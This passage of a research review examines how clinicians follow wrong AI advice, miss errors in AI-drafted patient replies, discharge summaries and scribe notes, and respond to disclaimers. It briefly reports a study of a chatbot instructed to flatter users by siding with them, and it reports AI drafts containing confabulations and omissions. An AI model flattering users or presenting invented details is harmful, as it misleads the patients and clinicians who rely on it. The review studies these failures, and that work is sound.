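The raw gap in scores is 11.6 points, but the trial's main result is an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjustment uses a statistical model to account for other differences between the groups. With only 22 doctors in each group, random assignment can easily put slightly stronger doctors in one of them. In effect, the model estimated that the doctors with flawed advice would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others if both groups had received the same advice, so the adjusted gap is wider by that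 amount.

Both figures are averages over six cases, although only three included flawed recommendations. If those recommendations did not lower scores on the other three, the loss on the affected cases was about twice as large, or 28 adjusted points. The loss would have been larger still among the doctors who read the recommendations.

Doctors in the trial still followed wrong AI advice after a 20-hour course. As Sánchez points out, the trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Skitka's flight simulations did include an untrained group, and training reduced commission errors. It is too early to dismiss training, but a hospital that relied on it alone would be taking a large risk. Changes to the screen may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial of 72 AI-trained doctors,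 found that on-screen cues about the AI's accuracy raised scores by 7.6 points.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians stop following bad advice once they see the results. In two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, participants imagined treating a fictitious disease with an unproven drug. They saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered. The classification was meaningless because the drug had the same effect in both groups.

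| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating (0 to 100) | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51 | 47.2 |

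The physicians largely followed the labels when treating patients, and at the end they still believed the labels were informative. In the second experiment, they also believed that an ineffective drug worked.

The labels could produce what looked like supporting evidence. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 23 "high sensitivity" patients, of whom about 16 recovered, and about 11 "low sensitivity" patients, of whom about 8 recovered. The recovery rate was the same, but anyone who remembered the number of recoveries instead of the rate would think the drug worked better in the "high sensitivity" group. Physicians who treated more patients also tended to rate the drug as more effective.

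In the first experiment, the physicians were sensible to give the classification some weight, because nothing suggested that it was unreliable and they saw too few patients to rule out a real difference of 20 points between the groups. The average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. Vinas and colleagues accept that deference may be reasonable when a doctor knows nothing about a disease. The physicians' ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse, because 60 patients were plenty to show that the drug was far less effective than those ratings implied.

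The AI was probably not the only cause of that belief. Neither experiment had a group that saw patients without labels, and earlier research had found that people often believe useless treatments work when most patients recover anyway. The labels explain the 20-point gap between the two ratings, but they may not explain why both were so far above zero.

It is also unclear how much it mattered that the labels came from an AI. In an earlier study, Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern among members of the public without describing the classification as AI-based. In the first experiment with physicians, neither their attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability significantly affected whom they treated. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Hospitals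 therefore probably could not solve the problem by screening out clinicians who are enthusiastic about AI.

### Trust and acceptance

Surveys often ask clinicians how much they trust an AI system, but their answers may not predict whether they follow its advice. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) measured both in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Their 68 participants, 59 nurses and 9 physicians, each reviewed 21 short cases with an AI recommendation, which was correct in 10 cases and wrong in 11. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it had been correct. They gained ten points for a good decision and lost ten for a bad one.

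Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, exactly half, and rejected about 16% of the correct ones. Those rates give a d′ of about 1, so participants had some ability to tell correct from wrong recommendations. They also trusted the wrong ones less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.

The first four recommendations were correct and the fifth was wrong. Of the 68 participants, 28 (41%) accepted the fifth. The acceptance rate for all wrong recommendations was higher, so there is no sign that repeated feedback made participants better at rejecting errors, although later cases may have been harder.

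Indifference may help explain this gap between trust and behaviour. The study's statistical model estimates a typical nurse's trust in a wrong recommendation on an easier case at about 4.0, the midpoint of the scale. Someone with no strong feeling either way who has to choose between two buttons might well accept half the time. Lower trust is still a poor safeguard if it only moves people from mild confidence to indifference. Some participants may also have accepted a wrong answer because they had no better one. Choudhury and colleagues did not test whether participants could diagnose the cases themselves, and most were nurses, who often do not make such diagnoses alone.

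Küper and colleagues (2025) reported a contrary result from 223 dermatologists classifying skin images. According to Choudhury and colleagues, the dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, but they relied little on the AI overall and mostly kept to their own judgement. Automation bias is therefore not inevitable. Specialists doing a familiar task may have a firm opinion before they consider the AI's advice.

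Low reliance on AI advice does not necessarily show good judgement. Experts may appear to rely more on correct advice simply because it more often agrees with what they already think. Specialist status does not always protect clinicians from following wrong advice, either. Choudhury and colleagues cite work by Gaube and colleagues in which substantial subgroups of both radiologists and less specialised physicians repeatedly followed inaccurate advice.

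### Does experience protect?

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, tested 259 Swedish doctors and medical students on ear infections. Participants diagnosed 21 photographs of eardrums, then saw the same photographs again with made-up probabilities attributed to an AI. The AI was right about 18 photographs and wrong about three. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75% the second time, but accuracy on the three photographs the AI got wrong fell from 41% to 25%.

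Participants answered before and after seeing the advice, so we can count how often they changed their minds. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they ended with a wrong answer in 174 of 322 cases (54%). When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer in 784 of 1,530 cases (51%). Participants therefore abandoned their first answer in about half of these disagreements, whether or not the AI was right. Their accuracy still improved overall because the AI was right much more often than they were, but a less accurate AI could have reduced it.

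Incorrect suggestions lowered the accuracy of even the most experienced physicians in Hedman and colleagues' study. Among physicians with at least 11 years' experience, accuracy on the three images fell from 56% to 36%, a loss of 20 percentage points, compared with 18 among students. Experience helped in a relative sense, since these physicians lost about a third of their correct answers and the students lost half. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the suggestions did not mislead the most experienced physicians, because their index of automation bias, on which values above 1 mean that the AI misleads people, was 1.4 for students and 0.9 for these physicians.

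Two smaller studies found stronger protection. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians the records of children who might have autism, with or without software that highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. The table compares their results with those from Sweden and Milan.

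| Study | What it measured | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedman and colleagues | Accuracy without AI, then with wrong AI | 35%, then 17% | 56%, then 36% |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | Scans rated unremarkable without AI, then with a false alarm | 63%, then 23% | 63%, then 63% |
| AuntMinnieEurope | Wrong ratings followed | 42% | 30% |
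| Leroy and colleagues | Correct decisions with wrong AI | 0% | 67% |

The most dramatic figures come from very few people. Judging from the percentages Leroy and colleagues published, the 0% represents four decisions by trainees, and the 67% represents six by fully trained clinicians. The aneurysm study had about three readers at each level, and the Milan study had two. Still, the most experienced group resisted wrong advice better in all of these studies, at least in relative terms, and Dratsch's larger experiment supports the same pattern. Experience very probably reduces automation bias, but we can't assume it eliminates the bias, because Dratsch's experts rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the AI was wrong.

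### Why the results vary so much

Experience probably matters because it makes advice easier to check. In the aneurysm study, some false alarms marked harmless variations in artery shape. A reader who has seen many of these variations can quickly dismiss the mark, but a beginner may mistake the variation for an aneurysm.

Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps most when a clinician can easily verify its output, for example by looking at a marked spot on an image. Checking a proposed diagnosis for a complicated case takes about as much work as diagnosing it from scratch. Several of the results fit this hypothesis. Taib's readers could inspect the AI's false alarms, and they dismissed more of them than they had without AI. When the AI missed a cancer, they had no mark to inspect and did much worse. In Dratsch's study, the AI suggested complete ratings, which a radiologist could verify only by rating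 the image again.

Difficulty has a similar effect. The three eardrums that the supposed AI got wrong were harder to assess even without advice, as Hedman and colleagues acknowledge, so participants were less likely to spot the mistakes. In the nurse study, participants' trust differed less between right and wrong recommendations when they considered a case difficult. That result is exploratory, but it is worrying if it holds, because clinicians most want help with difficult cases.

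The experiments show no clear tendency for people to reject more advice when more of it is wrong. Participants followed wrong advice about half the time in both the Swedish study, where the AI was wrong on 14% of images, and the nurse study, where it was wrong on 52% of recommendations. In Milan, where 30% of the AI's ratings were wrong, they followed wrong advice about a third of the time. The studies differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether the error rate matters. A proper test would show similar clinicians the same cases and vary only the error rate.

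### Would real patients make clinicians more careful?

These experiments may overstate how often clinicians follow wrong AI advice, because a wrong answer could not harm a patient. A radiologist on her fortieth test image may accept a plausible rating that she would question if a patient were waiting for the result.

The evidence on incentives gives this objection only limited support. The nurses could win or lose points and still accepted half of the wrong advice, though points are a much weaker incentive than a real patient's welfare. Mosier tried to make pilots feel accountable, but this made no significant difference.

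A stronger objection is that these studies gave participants less information than doctors have in a clinic, where they can examine the patient, look up old records, order another test or ask a colleague. The physicians in Vinas's study had only a label and a list of recoveries. Hedman's participants saw each eardrum for 30 seconds and could not test how it moved, which is an important part of diagnosing fluid behind it. Removing these checks could easily make people more dependent on the AI.

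Other features of the experiments probably make clinicians more careful than usual. People who know that researchers are studying their decisions may examine cases more closely. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and no patients waiting. Frequent errors also give participants more reason to distrust the AI than they would have with a usually reliable system.

The computer-read electrocardiograms described earlier allow a rough comparison with real care. Clinicians accepted about a quarter of the wrong readings, compared with one third to one half of the wrong advice in the experiments. This somewhat supports the view that vignettes overstate how often clinicians follow wrong advice. But the electrocardiogram figure comes from an older technology and a single kind of error, so it doesn't show how much to lower laboratory estimates in general. A quarter is still a high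 rate for clinicians who had real patients and the tracing to check.

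## Do clinicians catch the errors in AI drafts they sign?

A doctor who gets a suggested diagnosis still has to write the order or the report, but an AI draft does that part too. Language models now write replies to patients, consultation notes and summaries of hospital stays, which a clinician reads, edits and signs. Signing a draft unchanged approves all of it, so approving takes less effort than disagreeing. Annie's false diagnoses entered a patient's record this way, even though a reviewer had noticed them.

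Drafts also make omissions hard to notice. A wrong dose is visible in the draft, but if the draft leaves out an allergy, every sentence may still be true, and the reader has to remember the allergy or find it in the record. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, give this as a reason omissions may be particularly difficult to catch. In a small experiment in *CARE* (2026), three clinicians each reviewed 25 medical documents, some with software that flagged possible omissions. Without the software, they found about half of the omissions, with individual clinicians ranging from 20% to 70%.

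### Replies to patients

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment that Biro and colleagues published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington each read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, and only one physician corrected all four.

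One of the messages described a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a buildup of acids in the blood that can kill without urgent treatment. The draft offered generic advice about stomach viruses, and only five of the 20 physicians flagged the problem, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The other drafts misspelled a drug's name, gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines and overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. At least 13 physicians missed each error, so there is no sign that they were more alert to the dangerous ones.

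A physician could catch the misspelling by proofreading the reply. But the advice about stomach viruses may have been accurate in itself, and a physician could see that it was wrong for this child only by working out the child's illness from the parent's message, which is most of the work the draft was supposed to save.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35–45%) sent each erroneous draft without any edits. Since at least 13 missed the error in each draft, at least four must have read it closely enough to edit it but left the error in.

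Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's drafts and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suspect that the many good drafts made the physicians less vigilant. If so, physicians might miss an even larger share of errors in a clinic where errors are rarer, although the experiments on AI advice showed no clear effect of the error rate.

The experiment had no group of physicians who wrote their own replies, so we can't tell how many of these errors the drafts caused. The misspelling obviously came from the draft, but a busy physician might have missed the blood clot anyway. Medical Economics describes the child's symptoms as textbook signs, and it would be surprising if 15 out of 20 physicians had attributed them to a virus without prompting.

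### Edit rate and detection rate

Hospitals can easily count edits, because their software can store both the draft and the signed version. To find out how many errors clinicians catch, someone else has to go through the drafts and list the errors first. The two rates have different denominators:

*edit rate = drafts changed ÷ drafts reviewed*

*detection rate = errors corrected ÷ errors in the drafts*

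A randomised trial in a paediatric emergency department measured both, as Yesil (2026) describes in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*. Researchers assigned 153 children who were going home to one of two groups. Staff either put together the discharge document from a standard template or edited a draft by a language model that ran on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 of the children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

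| What clinicians did with the AI drafts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the draft | 48 of 58 | 83% |
| Removed an addition that nothing in the record supported | 18 of 22 | 82% |
| Corrected a wrongly expanded abbreviation | 6 of 22 | 27% |

Clinicians corrected 24 of 44 errors (55%) across both kinds, but an administrator who saw only the first row would probably conclude that review was working well.

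Clinicians may have done so much worse on abbreviations because a wrong expansion can still look plausible. "BS normal" in a note can mean that breath sounds, bowel sounds or blood sugar were normal, and a discharge document could mention any of them. If the note meant breath sounds but the draft says "bowel sounds normal", the clinician would have to go back to the note to find the error. An unsupported addition is easier to catch because it describes something the clinician doesn't remember happening. The trial did not test this explanation, but it fits the experiments on advice, in which people coped better with errors they could check at a glance.

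The uncorrected errors seem to have been minor. Although 20 of the 44 errors survived, reviewers rated no discrepancy in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. This is reassuring about that model's drafts in that department, but it is much weaker evidence that clinicians' review stops serious errors, because the drafts may have contained none. With only 58 AI-assisted documents in the sample, the true rate of serious discrepancies could still be as high as about 5%. The AI drafts made no measurable difference to how well families understood the information.

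Many edits have nothing to do with errors. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI scribes' drafts with the final notes and found that clinicians added hedging more often than they removed it in the passages they replaced. Changing "pneumonia" to "possible pneumonia" may correct an overstated claim, or it may just be how that doctor writes. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which uses clinicians' versions of hospital summaries to improve a model's drafts, needs detailed rules to separate corrections from differences in style. Rewording the same information does not count as a change under these rules. According to the rules, many details found only in the AI's version are also clinically valid, so a clinician who leaves one out has not necessarily judged it wrong.

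A low edit rate is just as ambiguous, because the draft may have been excellent or the reader may have been tired. Even so, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* lists edit distance, the number of characters changed, among the common measures in research on AI replies. The review found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always needed to edit the ones they did use. They seem more careful than Biro's physicians, but we can't tell from the amount of editing whether they would have recognised the child's ketoacidosis.

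### Summaries of hospital stays

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) show in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* that fewer edits can be a misleading sign of quality. They took 100 hospital stays at NYU Langone Health in New York, each with one summary by the patient's own doctors and one by an AI tool from Epic. Ten junior doctors edited the summaries without knowing who or what wrote them, with ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary. Eight senior doctors then compared the edited versions, also without knowing the source.

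The junior doctors changed 31.5% of the text in the AI summaries and 44.8% in the human ones. Small and colleagues take this as evidence that the AI summaries were better to begin with. But the senior doctors found more confabulations (false or invented statements) in the edited AI versions. In 200 comparisons, they rated the human version freer of confabulations 52 times and the AI version 19 times, and saw no difference in the other 129.

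The summaries that needed fewer edits had more errors left in them. Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead clinicians who are short of time to make more documentation errors than they do now. But the junior doctors may have only failed to remove errors that were already in the drafts, rather than making new ones. Nobody counted the errors before the editing, so the study cannot show what share of them the doctors caught.

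The senior doctors also rated the AI summaries as clearly more complete than the human ones and about equal in overall quality. Of the 52 comparisons that favoured the human version on confabulations, 43 favoured it only slightly. The senior doctors attributed many of the confabulations to awkward wording or events in the wrong order. The ordering errors may have occurred because the tool's 2023 models could not take in a whole record at once and had to work from summaries of summaries. Newer models don't need this workaround. NYU and Epic have since linked the facts in each draft to the notes they came from, so that doctors can check them faster.

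The test may have been unfair to the reviewers. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, point out that the junior doctors did not know the patients and may have needed more than ten minutes with the record to spot subtle errors. A doctor who had treated the patient all week would probably catch more, but hospitals do not always have one available when the patient goes home.

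In a ten-week pilot at Stanford, an AI tool emailed hospital doctors a new draft summary for each patient every night, according to TechTarget. *Physician Reported Safety Outcomes* reports that the doctors used AI text in 219 of 384 discharges (57%) and gave detailed feedback on 100 summaries. They found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They judged that 88 could not have caused harm even if left unedited, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. Two independent investigators later decided that this one posed no risk.

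The doctors who rated the summaries were the same ones who had to catch the errors, and they couldn't report omissions they hadn't noticed. The 25% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, at least for those 100 summaries. The doctors also chose which summaries to rate. They gave feedback on 40% of those they used but only 7% of those they didn't, so the ratings may leave out some of the worst drafts. The pilot is decent evidence that the drafts rarely contained an obvious danger. But most of Biro's physicians also thought their drafts were safe, and the pilot had no seeded errors to test whether doctors would catch a dangerous mistake that was hard to see.

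Sending the drafts by email may have helped. Doctors had to choose to add the text to the record, and in 43% of discharges they chose not to. If a draft is already in the discharge form, the doctor has to take the extra step of removing it. The pilot did not compare the two arrangements, but the difference would be worth testing.

The tool also checked its drafts for hallucinations before sending them, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). That may be partly why the doctors found so few hallucinations and so many omissions. Software can compare each statement in a draft with the patient's record, but this kind of check will not find information the draft left out.

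*MedAgentBrief*, a conference abstract from the Stanford team, reports that the average burnout score of ten doctors fell from 1.75 to 1.2, on a scale from 0 to 4, after they started using the tool. The study had no comparison group, and the doctors' ratings of their workload did not change significantly. The doctors thought they were saving more than ten minutes on each summary, but Stanford University (2026) reports that computer logs showed a saving of three minutes at best. The researchers' explanation is that correcting a text feels easier than writing one, which is a benefit to an exhausted doctor. The small saving in time also suggests that the doctors were not just approving the drafts without checking them.

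One doctor told the university that the drafts helped most with complicated patients she had met shortly before they went home after a long stay. But she was also least able to check those patients' summaries from her own knowledge.

### AI scribes

An AI scribe can introduce errors when speech recognition turns the recorded consultation into a transcript, and again when a language model turns the transcript into a note. O'Kane and colleagues describe a speech recognition system that changed an instruction about wearing an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Such systems also often drop or mistranscribe "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's only answer to a question.

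*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) reports that the model hallucinated 1.47% of the sentences in its notes and omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Pimenta works for Tortus, a company that makes AI scribes. According to O'Kane and colleagues, 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody had corrected them. That is about one serious hallucination for every 155 sentences. If a typical note had 30 sentences, a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would have to catch about four of these hallucinations.

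The best result in O'Kane and colleagues' review is a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% before human review to 7.8% after it. This reduction of almost nine tenths is far better than doctors managed in Biro's experiment or the paediatric trial. But the notes were made by speech recognition, which tends to put the wrong word in an otherwise sensible sentence, and readers often notice those errors. A language model writes smooth sentences whether or not they are true. The result shows that review can work very well on conspicuous errors, but it would be a mistake to expect the same from review of a modern scribe's notes.

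The errors most likely to survive review are omissions and plausible wrong details. A sentence that has lost one word, like the "null" in Healthwatch's example, still reads well. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, summarises a trial of two AI scribes in outpatient clinics. Some measures of burnout improved, but both products continued to make clinically significant mistakes.

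Clinicians also leave many gaps in the notes they write themselves. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which nurses omitted from the written record about half of the patient problems they had discussed. They also report that, in direct comparisons, AI left out less than clinicians did but added more irrelevant detail and more hallucinations. An AI scribe could therefore make records better on average while adding errors that a doctor writing from memory would never have made, much as Skitka's students performed better with an aid that also misled them.

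Careful review also takes some of the time a scribe saves. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note. They may have little to check it against, because some products delete the recording and the transcript. O'Kane and colleagues prefer automatic deletion where appropriate, which has good privacy reasons behind it. But once the recording is gone, the clinician's memory is the only check on the note, and nobody can later count the errors the clinician missed. A clinic that wants to know what share of errors its clinicians catch would have to keep recordings of at least a sample of visits, with the patients' consent, until someone has compared them with the signed notes.

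## Do disclaimers change what people do?

If clinicians miss errors in the drafts they sign, the simplest response is to add a line telling them to check. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) cites older research on warnings, which found that disclaimers work only on people who notice them, understand them and consider them relevant. Even then, the line prevents harm only if those people check the answer, find the error and give up the wrong answer.

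In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, a warning has to raise skepticism, lead to successful verification and so reduce reliance on the wrong answer. A general disclaimer appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't show people which ones to doubt. Unless it leads them to check, it can only make them warier of every answer.

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings, which are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though few studies have tested them. Nearly all 18 studies measured reliance, but few measured skepticism directly. When a warning fails, we therefore usually can't tell whether it didn't make people more skeptical or whether their skepticism didn't change how much they relied on the system.

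### Warnings that few people reach

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above the search results. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, a reprint of a 2026 Guardian investigation, reports that people who searched for medical advice first saw a summary with no disclaimer. They had to click "Show more" and read to the end of the extra text to find one, in a smaller and lighter font. It told them to consult a professional and warned that AI responses may include mistakes.

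Google did not deny any of this. A spokesperson replied that the summaries often mention seeking medical attention "when appropriate", in addition to what the company called a clear disclaimer. Advice to see a doctor is more useful in the middle of a summary than at the bottom, but it doesn't tell the reader that the summary may be wrong. If a summary wrongly says that a symptom is harmless, it probably won't advise seeing a doctor, and the reader will have no reason to see one.

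The investigation did not measure what readers did, so it can't show how many people the placement harmed. It does show that the placement limits how many people the warning could help. If only one reader in ten reached the end of the expanded text, the warning could not affect the other nine, however well Google worded it.

### How often AI models give a warning

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted answers in which the model stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share fell every year:

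| Year of model's release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety. Most of the 2024 average comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, at 57.2%, so the other models released that year had almost stopped giving them. Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure looks too low, because one of the four models from that year gave disclaimers on at least 26% of each type of image.

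The decline looks less alarming if we count advice to see a doctor, which Sharma and colleagues deliberately excluded. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), sent 227 questions from real patients to four models and found that 97% of the 908 answers advised seeing a professional. Grok 3, which was in both studies, gave no disclaimers by Sharma and colleagues' narrower definition, but 89% of its answers in the second study told the patient to see a doctor, sometimes urgently.

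*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. About 85% of the answers recommended a professional, but only 11% carried a disclaimer. Disclaimers appeared in 14% of answers to patients and caregivers and 6% of answers to clinicians. The lower rate for clinicians is a concern because they also follow wrong advice and, unlike patients and caregivers, can prescribe.

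All four models in the study by Reis and colleagues gave stronger referrals when the patient's question was more urgent, so a referral is more informative than a fixed notice. But GPT-4o gave only 23 urgent referrals, two of them for low-urgency questions, so at least 19 of the 40 most urgent questions did not get one. GPT-4o also graded the answers, and for some of them its grades matched doctors' grades only moderately well.

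### Tests of general warnings

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with a choice of two diagnoses. After choosing one, students saw an explanation, supposedly from ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. Half the students also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the notice and 15.9% with it.

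The paper's title slightly overstates this result. The students followed the AI so rarely that a warning had little room to reduce their reliance, as Kıyak and colleagues acknowledge. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.46 to 2.59, so the true rate with the notice could be anywhere from about 8% to about 32%. Each case deliberately fitted both diagnoses, so the trial could not test whether the notice helped students spot errors. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned students explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others. The difference could reflect more careful thought or chance (p = 0.059).

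In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested whether people could tell good advice from bad. They recruited 400 people online to answer two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants gave an answer, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. The advice was good about half the time. One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a disclaimer asking them to verify it. A third group saw the advice with the words the model was least sure of highlighted in red or pink. A fourth group saw advice that implied the answer without stating it.

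The table shows results for the logic questions when the advice contradicted a participant's first answer. The d′ values for discrimination are calculated from the published rates.

| | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

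Surprisingly, the disclaimer did best, although it was the simplest of the three measures. Highlighting reduced reliance on wrong advice but seems to have reduced reliance on correct advice nearly as much. It also made participants rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

The disclaimer's success did not extend to the bean task. If we count people as relying on advice when they moved more than halfway towards it, the disclaimer reduced reliance on good advice from 80% to 74% and on bad advice from 61% to 53%. Participants may have become slightly warier, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad. Their d′, which measures this ability, was 0.56 without the disclaimer and 0.57 with it.

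The logic result is weak evidence. Bo and colleagues compared three interventions with plain advice on the logic questions and at three thresholds on the beans. Only one of the twelve comparisons showed a significant improvement in the ratio of appropriate to inappropriate reliance, with a p-value of 0.04, and one in twelve could easily be luck. However, the disclaimer asked people to verify the advice in an experiment that told them not to consult outside sources, so they could only reexamine the question. That may be enough to expose an error on a logic puzzle, whereas looking longer at a jar of beans doesn't help much. A disclaimer might therefore do more good where checking is easy, which would fit the evidence on clinicians, but nobody has tested this directly.

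A larger experiment found that stronger wording can increase skepticism without clearly reducing reliance. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some participants saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation stating only that the chatbot was AI, which had no detectable effect. Others saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. This warning lowered their trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust, but they remained about as convinced that they were in the right and were no more willing to repair the relationship.

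Ibrahim and colleagues worry that such labels offer "a false sense of protection". The warning's effects on trust and influence may differ less than they suggest, because its effect on trust was slight and it may have had a small effect on both. Participants' belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.03. These participants saw a prominent, specific warning for the whole conversation, and it barely helped. More people would see Google's disclaimer if it were at the top of the page, but we shouldn't expect too much from that change alone.

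### Habituation

In all of these experiments, the warning was fairly new to the participants. Kıyak's students saw it with three cases, Bo's participants with four questions, and Ibrahim's during one conversation. A doctor who uses an AI scribe might see the same notice twenty times a day.

A disclaimer appears with every answer, and most answers are fine, so there is a particular risk that people will stop noticing it. The same habituation causes alert fatigue in hospitals. Bo and colleagues expect habituation to weaken their disclaimer's effect over time, and suggest that such notices may work best for new or occasional users. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of on-screen risk warnings for chatbot users, recommends prioritizing serious concerns and cutting redundant warnings, but notes that only longer trials can show whether this keeps people's attention.

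Repeated disclaimers might even reassure users. *The Transparency Trap* suggests that users may take an admission of possible error as a sign that the system is honest and knows its own limits.

### Telling people where the system fails

A description of a known weakness gives people more usable information than a general warning. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested such descriptions with 225 people, who had to detect fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Each person labelled 30 items. Some worked alone, some had an AI's suggestions, and some had the suggestions plus descriptions of where the AI did badly. Everyone who had suggestions was told that the AI was 90% accurate.

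The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but only 3 of 10 items from two problem groups, such as reviews with more than three exclamation marks or two similar species of woodpecker. The descriptions appeared only on those ten items and either gave the AI's accuracy for that type of item or named the two classes it often confused.

People who saw the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people without AI in two of the three tasks. They were not significantly more accurate than people who had the AI without descriptions. These results are weaker than Blanchard and colleagues' claim that the descriptions improved all three tasks. The descriptions clearly helped with only one of the six problem groups, the woodpeckers. In that group, people who saw the AI's suggestions without descriptions had done worse than people working alone, so the descriptions undid harm caused by the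 AI.

Even a clear warning may not help people who don't know how to act on it. In the fake-review task, participants were told that the AI was right only 20% of the time on one type of review. A review is either real or fake, so anyone who always chose the opposite of the AI's answer would have been right 80% of the time. Yet participants did not do significantly better on these reviews than people who weren't given the description. Cabrera and colleagues think participants may not have known whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. The woodpecker description was easier to act on, because people could look at the picture and see which of the two birds it was.

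The descriptions may also have encouraged people to rely on the AI when no description appeared. That was fine in this experiment, where the AI was 95% accurate on those items. In a hospital, it could be dangerous if the developer had missed a weakness, because clinicians might take the lack of a warning to mean the output was safe.

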